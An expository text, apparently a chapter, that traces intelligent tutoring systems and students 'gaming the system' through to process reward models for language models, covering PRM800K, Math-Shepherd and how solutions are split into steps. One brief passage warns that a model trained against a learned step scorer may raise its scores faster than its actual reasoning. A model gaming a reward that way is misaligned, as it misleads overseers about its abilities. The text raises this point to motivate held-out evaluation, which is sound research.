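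Example-tracing tutors offered a cheaper route, which Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe. The author doesn't write general rules and needs no programming. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The author lays out the boxes and buttons that students will use.
2. The author solves a problem on that screen, and the software records each step as a link in a graph. Other ways of solving the problem become other paths.
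3. The author widens the graph, for instance by accepting a range of values for a step or letting students do some steps in any order.
4. The author attaches hints to the links, and can add links for common errors with their own messages.
5. The author turns the graph into a template and fills in new numbers from a spreadsheet to create similar problems.

The tutor then compares each student's steps with the paths in the graph. Step 3 saves a lot of recording. If students can do four steps in any order, there are 24 possible paths, but the author can demonstrate one and mark the steps as unordered.

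*Example-tracing Tutors*, a later review by Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, gives a figure of 50 to 100 hours of development per hour of teaching. The 2009 paper estimates that costs fell by a factor of 4 to 8. Both papers compare new projects with older estimates from other projects, not with the same tutor built in two ways, so the exact saving is uncertain. The method has certainly been practical. About 44,000 students had used tutors built with these tools by the time of the later review.

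Example tracing, like model tracing, treats a step as wrong by default. It counts a step as correct only if the step fits a path in the graph. In the ticket problem, the tutor would mark 3x − 18 = 0 wrong unless the tutor's author had allowed for that line. Aleven and colleagues say that the method can handle only problems with a moderate number of branching solutions, though this often causes no difficulty in practice.

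Other researchers tried to learn the missing knowledge from examples. Aleven and colleagues report that ASPIRE, a system that generates constraints from an author's solutions, could reproduce 90% of the constraints in existing tutors. If a tutor accepts any solution that violates no constraint, each constraint in the missing 10% could let some wrong solutions through.

In *I learn from you, you learn from me*, Fossati, Di Eugenio and colleagues instead used records of past students. Their tutor, iList, teaches linked lists, which store data as items that each point to the next. It uses the records to build a graph of the states that students' lists passed through and the commands that led from one to another. For the easiest problem to learn, the graph matched 80% of states after 4 recorded sessions and more than 90% after 40. For the hardest, reaching 80% took 52 sessions.

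The system also scores each state with a lower bound on the chance that a student who passes through it will reach a correct solution, calculated by adding up the probabilities of the ten most likely paths to success. This score resembles those of PRMs that estimate the chance of eventually getting the right answer. A learned scorer like this can acquire a default that nobody chose. If the only recorded students to reach a sound but unusual state gave up there, that state scores zero, and the tutor gives discouraging feedback.

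Learned scorers that tend to give low scores to steps unlike those in their training data will probably reject valid but unusual reasoning, while those that tend to give such steps high scores will probably miss new kinds of mistake. Researchers will therefore need to measure the two error rates separately.

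## Cognitive Tutors in schools: gaming and transfer

When tutors moved from development into ordinary classrooms, some students got steps accepted without working them out, and others improved in the tutor but did no better on tests outside it. Both problems had little to do with gaps in the tutors' rules.

### Getting a step accepted without working it out

Suppose a student reaches the last line of the ticket problem and enters 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn. The tutor rejects the first five numbers and accepts the sixth. All six verdicts are correct, but the student has learned only that the answer is 6. A student who clicks quickly through the hints also learns only the answer, if the last hint gives it.

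Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, called this "gaming the system" and defined it as getting answers accepted and moving through the curriculum by exploiting regularities in the tutor's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. Baker, in *Gaming the System*, traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when students used teaching programs through a teletype. He recalls that some researchers had called it "sleazing", a high-school student's word.

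Estimates of how common gaming is depend on what researchers count. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) puts the share of students who game at least some of the time at 10 to 40% across the systems studied. In 2000, Aleven and Koedinger linked hint abuse, one form of gaming, to poorer learning. *The Help Tutor* (Roll, Aleven and McLaren) notes that students often ask for too much help or too little, so a student who seldom asks isn't necessarily using the tutor well.

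### What observers saw in five classrooms

Baker and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use a tutor on scatterplots for two class periods. An observer looked at one student for 20 seconds, recorded the first behaviour seen, and moved to the next student in an order fixed before the lesson. The observer watched from the corner of the eye while appearing to look at someone else, to avoid changing the students' behaviour. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

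Students' average score rose from 40% before the tutor lesson to 71% after it. They spent 82% of the time on the task, 11% chatting about other things and only 3% gaming. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with final test scores (−0.38). The correlation was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for earlier test scores and general achievement. The correlation for chatting was −0.19, which was not statistically significant.

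Students who gamed often also knew less at the start, so the researchers compared them with students who had equally low first scores but never gamed:

| Group | Students | Test before | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap between 44% and 68% is large, but with only eight students in the first group it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The groups are also less distinct than they look, because the observers probably saw most of the 17 students who gamed do it only once (3% of 563 observations is about 17). Such a rough measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker. But the study can't show that gaming caused the lower scores, since students who found the lesson hard may have both gamed more and learned less.

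Boredom seems an unlikely explanation, because the eight frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as students who never gamed (15% against 14%). Baker and colleagues suggest two other explanations but could not tell which was right. Some students may care more about finishing than about learning, in which case they would learn less even when they weren't gaming. Or students may game on the steps they find hardest, so that even a small amount of gaming removes the practice they most need.

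### How gaming distorts estimates of mastery

Bayesian knowledge tracing offers some protection against gaming because the tutor counts only the first attempt at each step. The tutor therefore records an error for the student who enters 1 to 6 and lowers its estimate of the student's mastery. A student who did this on every step should never reach the mastery threshold.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways a patient student could advance without learning the material. A tutor eventually runs out of new problems and assigns old ones again, so a student who remembers the answers can get them right on the first try. Teachers also reported moving students on to the next lesson so that they didn't fall too far behind.

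Lucky guesses can also raise the estimate, especially on steps with few options. With the invented parameters used earlier for BKT, three correct steps in a row are always enough to reach the 0.95 threshold. A student who knows nothing and chooses at random between two options has a 51% chance of such a run within the first ten steps. Those parameters assume a guess rate of 0.2, and a rate fitted to two-option steps would be higher. But a single rate for everyone would still be too low for students who always guess and too high for those who never do.

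Gaming can also make the estimate of a student's knowledge too low. If a student knows the rule but clicks on a hint out of impatience, the tutor records an error and may assign extra problems. The record then reflects how the student used the tutor as well as what the student knows.

### Attempts to stop it

One remedy was to make progress depend on unaided work. Anderson and colleagues cite research from 1989 in which students who overused hints learned little, and say that linking help to knowledge tracing dealt with this effectively. Students who must eventually solve problems without help have little reason to ask for it when they don't need it. The incentive is sensible, but Anderson and colleagues give no figures for its effect, and it is weaker when problems repeat or teachers promote students.

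Other designers split each hint into several levels, delayed the next level, or removed the final hint that gave the answer. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet conclusively shown what effect this had. These changes can also hurt students who use help properly. Anderson and colleagues found that vague first hints often annoyed students, and some then decided the help was not worth using.

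In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) tested a more direct approach. Their tutor volunteered help and, for some students, also discouraged unnecessary requests. Those students asked for help much less often. Across the study, students who asked for less help scored higher on the final test, although stronger students may have needed less. Among students with low first scores, those whom the tutor discouraged gained slightly more than the others, but the difference was only marginally significant. The paper also discusses a new type of help abuse.

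Baker and colleagues had warned that preventing gaming could become an "arms race", in which students find a new way to game each redesign. They preferred to detect gaming as it happened and respond only to the students who did it. One idea was an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading. They recognised that this would reward students for trying to learn, or at least for behaving in ways the software counted as trying.

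A remedy for gaming that works in the laboratory may not last in classrooms. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In classrooms, Baker found that students typically stopped when a teacher asked and started again once the teacher walked away. His group later compared lessons on 79 features and found a combination that predicted much of the difference in how often students gamed them. This let the group redesign a tutor without those features, in the hope of reducing gaming without interrupting students.

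### Why the algebra tutor made no difference

A student can complete every step without gaming the tutor and still be unable to use the skill elsewhere. In the 1987–88 school year, Anderson's group compared classes that used its algebra tutor with classes that didn't and found no difference in test scores.

The researchers attributed this mainly to the tutor's screen layout, which showed a calculation as a set of boxes, each containing part of the procedure. On paper, students had to write one equation under another, and it was not obvious how to turn the boxes into those lines. The researchers gave a lesser reason too: some students were learning to manipulate symbols quite well without a tutor, while others often missed class or did not participate.

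This explanation came after the result, and the group did not test it by changing only the screen. Evidence from the group's other tutors supports it, however. A later tutor for algebra word problems, whose screen more obviously matched the paper test, produced large gains in the laboratory, though the group never tried it in a classroom. Word problems are also harder, so students had more to gain from help.

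The geometry tutor showed that students can transfer skills to paper from an interface that looks different. Students built proofs on screen as diagrams, with the given facts at the bottom and the conclusion at the top, and could afterwards write conventional two-column proofs. Their teacher had explained how the two forms corresponded. Students of the programming tutors had little trouble typing commands they had learned to choose from menus, but had some difficulty with syntax, because the tutor's editor had always supplied it.

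Anderson and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on which production rules the two settings share, and on whether students can see how to convert an action in one into an action in the other. They began to design the screen before writing the rules, because a tutor teaches students to solve problems on that screen. They also tried to build tutors around ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, that students could keep using after the course.

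This weakens the case for using accepted steps to measure algebra skill. A student may have mastered every rule in the tutor's model, but some of those rules may apply only to the boxes in the tutor's interface.

### Gains that came with one teacher

The geometry tutor's classroom results were much better than the algebra tutor's, but they depended heavily on how schools used it. In 1986–87 the researchers compared classes with and without the tutor under the same teacher. They fitted an equation to scores on a paper test of proofs, marked out of 80:

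Predicted score = 35 + 7.5 × last year's algebra grade + 14 for a student with a computer to themselves, or + 4 for a student who shared one

The grade runs from 1 for a D to 4 for an A. For a student with a B, the equation gives 57.5 without the tutor, 71.5 with the tutor on their own computer and 61.5 with it on a shared one. The 14-point gain was more than one standard deviation, but the 4-point gain could have been due to chance. Students shared because the school did not have enough computers for everyone.

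Results from a later version of the tutor clarified the teacher's role. Students of a teacher who had worked closely on the project did better than others only if they also used the tutor. Those who had both averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. Students who had that teacher without the tutor, the tutor with another teacher, or neither averaged just over three.

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, calculate that the tutor raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations with the experienced teacher and lowered them by 0.23 with two teachers who were new to it. The new teachers treated the tutor as a replacement for themselves and marked papers while students worked. Only one teacher had experience with the tutor, so we can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the teacher's other strengths.

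By 1995, every positive classroom evaluation by Anderson's group had involved teachers who had spent a long time on the project. There was some evidence that other teachers could catch up, as students seemed to gain more in a teacher's second year with a tutor.

### The RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested a later algebra course under more ordinary conditions and published the results in 2014. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), the randomised trial covered 51 school districts in seven American states. Teachers had four days of training. The course called for three days of classroom teaching and two days with the software each week, while the comparison schools kept their existing algebra courses.

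IES, the research institute of the US Department of Education, summarises the results by year and school level:

| Year of use | High schools | Middle schools |
|---|---|---|
| First | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Second | About 0.2 standard deviations higher, statistically significant | Similar estimate, but not statistically significant |

An effect of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. IES suggests that the middle-school estimate may not have been statistically significant because there were fewer students. The second-year result for high schools came from a new group of 5,738 students, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's review of the high-school trial (2016), so the improvement can't be due to students having a second year of tutoring. It fits the earlier observation that teachers need about a year to get used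 to a tutor, but the trial did not test that explanation.

The results are also less certain than they appear in the table. For grades 8 to 12, the What Works Clearinghouse lists no significant difference after either one or two years. It rejected the middle-school trial in 2016 because the two groups had not been shown to be comparable, but accepted it in 2026 and listed no significant effect in either year of the trial.

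The trial tested a whole course, including its textbook, lessons and training, so we can't tell from it how much the software's judgments of individual steps contributed. It does show that the large gains from early tutors were a poor predictor of gains in ordinary schools.

### How the test changes the result

The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. The RAND trial used a commercial algebra exam, whereas many earlier studies used tests that the researchers or teachers had written themselves. Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring systems and found that the type of test was the feature most strongly related to the size of the effect. The table gives effects in standard deviations:

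| Evaluations | Local tests | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| All tutoring systems, average | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Cognitive Tutors, average | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Early algebra tutor, 1997 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Pre-algebra tutor, grade 7 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Pre-algebra tutor, grade 8 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The averages alone could mislead, because studies that used standardised tests also tended to be larger and to involve younger students and mathematics. The last three rows are better evidence, since each compares the two kinds of test within one study. The effect was larger on the local test in all three, though the gap in grade 8 was small.

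The local tests may still have been fair. Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials. They argue that the local tests measured the problem solving that Cognitive Tutors were designed to teach, while multiple-choice exams put more weight on recognising the right answer. A school that cares about problem solving might reasonably prefer the local tests. But if the tutors had greatly improved students' algebra in general, the standardised scores should have risen by more than 0.12 standard deviations.

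Once a language model can change its behaviour in response to a learned scorer, its step scores will probably rise faster than its ability to reason. To measure the difference, researchers will need tests that played no part in training the model or the scorer, and that resemble the work people want the model to do.

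## PRM800K: step labels made by people

Researchers built the early PRMs by having people judge a sample of steps and training a neural network to imitate their judgments. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 of these step labels. A DeepMind experiment in 2022 had suggested that step labels made little difference to how many answers were right.

### A first comparison on school word problems

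*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers are all whole numbers. It counted both wrong final answers and right answers that the policy had reached through at least one wrong step. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer of 12.

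Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution. They marked the first step that gave incorrect information or that the policy would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before it as correct, and labelled that step and every later one as incorrect. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found a problem ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

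They trained a PRM on these labels, and an outcome scorer on whether solutions reached the right answer. Each scorer then helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem, all from a policy that had learned from human-written solutions:

| How the researchers chose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
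| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two scorers' results are too close to tell which is better. Annotators checked only 200 right answers for each method, and the 4.4% could be from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake. Because there were so few step labels, the PRM also started from the outcome scorer's weights, which may have made the two more alike.

The outcome scorer's verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This goes against the expectation from Bayesian knowledge tracing that a scorer could predict right answers well and still judge the steps poorly. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

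Feedback on answers alone did more harm when it was used to train the policy. A policy that learned only from its own right answers got 23.5% of final answers wrong, close to the 22.3% in the table. But 19.8% of its right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4%.

### How the labelling worked

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems, from a set of high-school competition questions called MATH, and collected about 80 times as many labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Labellers gave each step one of three labels:

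- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and makes progress towards the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct and reasonable, and easy to check, but makes no progress. Labellers also used this for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.
- **Negative:** anything else.

In the ticket problem, 2 + 3x = 20 would be positive, rewriting it as 20 = 3x + 2 would probably be neutral, and 5x = 20 would be negative.

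At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point, and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but led nowhere. About 95% of the data came from a simpler procedure:

1. The policy wrote several complete solutions to each problem.
2. The current PRM scored them, and the researchers picked out the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer.
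3. Labellers worked through each solution from the top and stopped at the first negative step.
4. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and started again, for ten rounds in all.

A solution that scores highly but ends in a wrong answer almost always contains a mistake that the PRM missed, so labeling its steps is especially informative. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

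Labellers could see the right answer but not a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one route. This should help with coverage, since a person can accept a sound step that no author anticipated. The labels still contain human error. To join the project, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

### Why labelling stopped at the first error

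Like the original LISP tutor, PRM800K's labellers did not have to judge the steps after the first mistake. This made step labels simpler to compare with outcome labels. If a solution is entirely correct, labelling every step gives the same information as labelling the whole solution right or wrong. If it contains a mistake, step labels add only the location of the first one. Stopping at the first mistake also saved work, because without an answer to check against, a person has to look for that mistake anyway to decide whether the solution is correct.

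During training, the PRM predicts the label at the end of each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives the objective for a simpler version with two labels. If pₜ is the PRM's probability that step t is correct and the first wrong step is step k, training tries to increase:

log p₁ + … + log pₖ₋₁ + log(1 − pₖ)

With the invented scores for the wrong ticket solution, this is log 0.95 + log 0.90, or about −0.16. The sum leaves out the scores for steps 3 and 4. For a correct solution, training increases the sum of log pₜ over all steps, which is the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions.

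### Better choices among many solutions

The PRM's top choice from 1,860 solutions per problem had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. An outcome scorer and a majority vote (taking the most common answer) did worse at every number of solutions, and the PRM's lead grew as the number increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome scorer, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, because it scored some of the extra wrong ones too highly.

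Some MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, so Lightman and colleagues also used questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each:

| Exam | Questions | PRM | Outcome scorer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
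| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, though on the competition questions it got only three or four more right than the outcome scorer. The outcome scorer did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. The outcome scorer was trained on about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the PRM was trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Step labels were clearly better at every amount of data. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for step labels from a good scorer than for step labels from people.

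The smaller comparison also suggested why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference. A few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared only as their number grew.

Both experiments checked only final answers, so they don't show how often the chosen solution's reasoning was sound. Lightman and colleagues give examples of errors that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a sensible-sounding step that counts five ways for this to happen, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so the probability is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

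Andes marked true but useless equations green, which suggested that a scorer of correctness would need a separate check for progress. The neutral label in PRM800K allowed a test of this. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps as good and as bad, and combined the step scores by product and by minimum. The four results ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems. So the distinction between neutral and good steps hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions, which have all reached an answer. It probably matters more when a scorer chooses each next step, as the long runs of neutral steps in the early labelling suggest.

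### Mostly correct steps in mostly wrong solutions

When they released PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues reported that 73.1% of its labelled steps were correct, but only 14.2% of its solutions were. The researchers chose mostly wrong solutions, but a wrong solution usually starts well, so most of the labelled steps are still correct. If the first error is in step 4, the solution contributes three steps labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, and labelling stops there.

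In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labels mark a step as correct, so a scorer that marked every step correct would match that share of the labels but catch no wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes PRMs' tendency to accept wrong steps partly to this imbalance.

Later work suggests that the solutions in PRM800K may be useful even without the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a PRM on the solutions alone. An existing language model estimated how plausible it was that the first error occurred at each position, and the PRM learned from these estimates. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM was competitive with PRMs trained on human step labels.

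### Where one step ends

The line breaks between steps in PRM800K don't always match the units of reasoning. In one solution, a single simplification is split into two steps. The first line has the values sin 180° = 0 and cos 180° = −1, and the next has the simplified expression. The designer of a rule-based tutor would probably treat these as one step, because they use one skill.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a model that divides a solution into steps and returns each step paired with its reward. By this definition, an outcome scorer is a PRM that treats the whole solution as one step. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps.

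Line breaks are easy to find and are still the most common way to split a solution into steps, according to *TRACES* (2026). *PACR* (2025) also cuts at full stops. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a cut at an awkward point can make a PRM penalise a valid step just because it is unfinished.

The policy can mark the end of each step itself. According to *TRACES*, prompting a model to do this is unreliable. *StepWiser* (2025) instead trained the policy on examples of well-divided reasoning and reports that this did not reduce the policy's performance.

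In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) split solutions into steps at low-confidence tokens, which are words or parts of words that the policy wrote despite giving them a low probability. They set the threshold so that about 2% of tokens became cuts. Only 2.7% of these low-confidence tokens were line breaks. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of all tokens but 21% of the low-confidence ones, so many cuts fell in the middle of a calculation.

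**High entropy** means that the policy's probabilities are spread widely over the possible next tokens. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cuts at up to five of the highest entropy peaks, at least ten tokens apart. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) also uses entropy peaks, to decide where to sample alternative continuations.

Entropy can differ even when confidence is the same. Suppose the policy gives the token it writes a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65.

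Both measures show where the policy was uncertain, which may not be where one skill ends and another begins. The policy may be uncertain about a calculation, but also about whether to write "so" or "therefore". *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the tutors' idea of a skill, for questions about images. It compares how likely each step is with the real image and with a blank one. If the image makes a large difference, it classifies the step as perception, and otherwise as reasoning. It then compares rewards only within each category. These two categories are still far coarser than the LISP tutor's rules.

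### One solution divided in two ways

Suppose a policy solves the ticket problem correctly but puts a line break in the middle of a sentence. A PRM gives these scores (invented):

| Line | Score at the end of the line |
|---|---|
| Let x be the price of a ticket, so 2 + 3x = 20. | 0.95 |
| Then 3x = 18. | 0.90 |
| Dividing both sides by 3 gives | 0.60 |
| x = 6. | 0.95 |

The third line gets a low score because it is incomplete. If we join it to the fourth and read the score only at the end of the sentence, the 0.60 disappears:

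| Division | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, cut at each line break | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Three steps, with the last two lines joined | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A wrong solution with scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80 has a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.80. It beats the correct solution under both rules if we cut at each line break and loses under both if we join the lines, even though the words and reasoning are the same in each case.

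The choice of where to read a PRM's scores seems to matter less when the PRM only has to choose among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues took four trained PRMs and read each one's scores at five random points instead of its usual ones. They ranked 64 solutions per problem by the minimum score. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and for one PRM it was higher with the random points.

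The position of the cuts mattered far more when Ding and colleagues used step scores to train a policy. They kept the number of cuts about the same and changed only where they fell:

| Training method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 61.2% |
| With step scores, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| With step scores, cuts at equal intervals | 29.8% |
| With step scores, cuts at random | 2.4% |

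The untrained model scored 49.8% with four worked examples in its prompt, so training with badly placed cuts made the model much worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that a badly cut piece mixes correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for it is partly wrong. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because five cuts divide a 1,000-token solution into pieces averaging 167 tokens, and pieces that long can easily mix good and bad steps even when the cuts fall at entropy peaks. The experiment used a single small model and didn't test cuts at line breaks, so it doesn't show that entropy peaks are the better place to cut.

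### Changing the size of the step

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested how often a PRM should check a solution in progress. Their search keeps the most promising partial solutions, lets the policy extend each by several lines, and then generates alternatives for the PRM to compare. An interval of one line means a check after every line, and an interval as long as the solution amounts to best-of-N. The best interval depended on the policy:

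| Policy | PRM | Interval with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (strong) | Small | 3 lines |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (medium) | Large | 2 lines |
| Llama-3.2-3B (weak, no special mathematics training) | Small | 1 line |

With the strong policy, checking every three lines reached about 88% on MATH-500, while checking every line reached about 87.5% and took four times the computation. Frequent checks were often redundant, since more than half of the PRM's scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two lines. With the medium policy, however, checking every four lines did worse than checking every two. On harder competition problems, longer intervals tended to work better for all three policies, perhaps because they let the search explore more approaches. The interval also affects how the search allocates its computation, so the gains don't come only from judging larger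 steps.

*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) merged neighbouring steps in PRM800K, gave each merged step the label of the last step in it, and trained PRMs on the merged steps as well as the originals. Merging in pairs raised best-of-N accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Merging in fours was less reliable. With one training objective, it gave no gain on one test and lowered accuracy on the other, compared with no merging. Because the merged steps were added to the original data, some of the benefit may have come from having more training examples.

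Larger merged steps are also harder to label. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two steps at a time because a group of four might contain one positive, two negative and one neutral step, which leaves no obvious label for the whole group. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) avoids this problem in correct solutions by merging only neighbouring steps with the same label. Each merged step gets a single reward, which also removes the incentive to split easy work into extra lines.

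*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) varied step size most directly, by cutting solutions into pieces with a fixed number of tokens. Its step scores were estimates of how much each piece contributed, not the output of a PRM, and it used them to train a policy to write shorter solutions. On MATH-500, accuracy was 83.6% with pieces of 150 tokens and 86.5% with pieces of 350. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy fell from 34.0% at 350 tokens to 29.0% at 650. The best size was 350 on three of the four tests and 450 on the other.

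The Andes evidence suggested that the benefit of smaller steps would level off. In these experiments it mostly did, though accuracy sometimes fell when steps became too small. LearnLab's explanation is that finer help matters only when the gap between steps is too wide for the learner. That may also apply here, since the weakest policy in Chen and colleagues' experiments was the one that did best with a check on every line.

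## Math-Shepherd: step labels estimated from sampled completions

People labelled PRM800K by reading solutions line by line. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a language model and a list of correct answers. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often it gets the answer right. The method became a common way to train PRMs because it needs no expert labour. But it measures the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is valid.

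### Counting the completions that succeed

Each sampled completion is a rollout, and the model that writes the rollouts is the completer. The labelling goes like this:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after the step to be labelled.
3. Have the completer write N rollouts from there, each ending in an answer.
4. Count the rollouts that reach the known answer, and call this number K.

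There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

Soft label = K / N

Hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 if K is 0

Suppose the completer writes eight rollouts from the wrong line 5x = 20 in the ticket problem. Seven end at x = 4. In the eighth, the completer checks that result, finds that three tickets at 4 pounds plus the fee come to only 14 pounds, goes back to the original equation and gets 6. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, so a PRM trained on the hard label learns to treat 5x = 20 as a correct step.

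Wang and colleagues used hard labels with eight rollouts per step, on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They then had each scorer choose among 256 solutions per test problem. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the policies:

| Policy and test | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
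| LLaMA2-70B, MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

These models are long out of date, but the results showed that a PRM could beat an outcome scorer without any human step labels. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. However, Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models similar to the policies, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. The result therefore doesn't show that Math-Shepherd's labels were more accurate.

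The researchers labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the estimated labels directly. With a large completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attributed to false positives.

### What eight rollouts can show

Let p be the chance that a single rollout from a step reaches the right answer. If the rollouts are independent, then:

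Chance that the hard label is 1 = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a step is flawed, but the completer repairs the flaw in 10% of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, so the flawed step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. Now suppose a step in another problem is valid, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of rollouts succeed. All eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, so the valid step gets the label "wrong" 66% of the time.

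| Rollouts per step | Flawed step gets "correct" | Valid step gets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Extra rollouts make the valid step less likely to be mislabeled but the flawed step more likely. A stricter rule has the opposite effect. If "correct" required at least two successes out of eight, the flawed step would be mislabeled 19% of the time and the valid one 94% of the time. Soft labels don't solve the problem either. With enough rollouts, they would approach 0.10 for the flawed step and 0.05 for the valid one, so the flawed step would get the higher label.

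The 57% resembles a guess rate in Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), and the 66% resembles a slip rate. They add up to more than 1, which in BKT makes a right step count as evidence that the student doesn't know the skill. If every step were like one of these two, the label "correct" would be evidence of a flaw. Real labels should be more reliable, because on any one problem a valid step usually gives a better chance of success than a flawed one.

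The comparison with BKT fails in two ways. Guess and slip rates describe the student whose work the tutor is marking, but the errors in rollout labels depend on the completer, which may not have written the solution. A different completer can therefore change the label of an unchanged step. A student may also learn between steps, so the order of right and wrong steps helps separate guessing from knowledge, whereas the order of rollouts carries no information because the completer doesn't learn between them.

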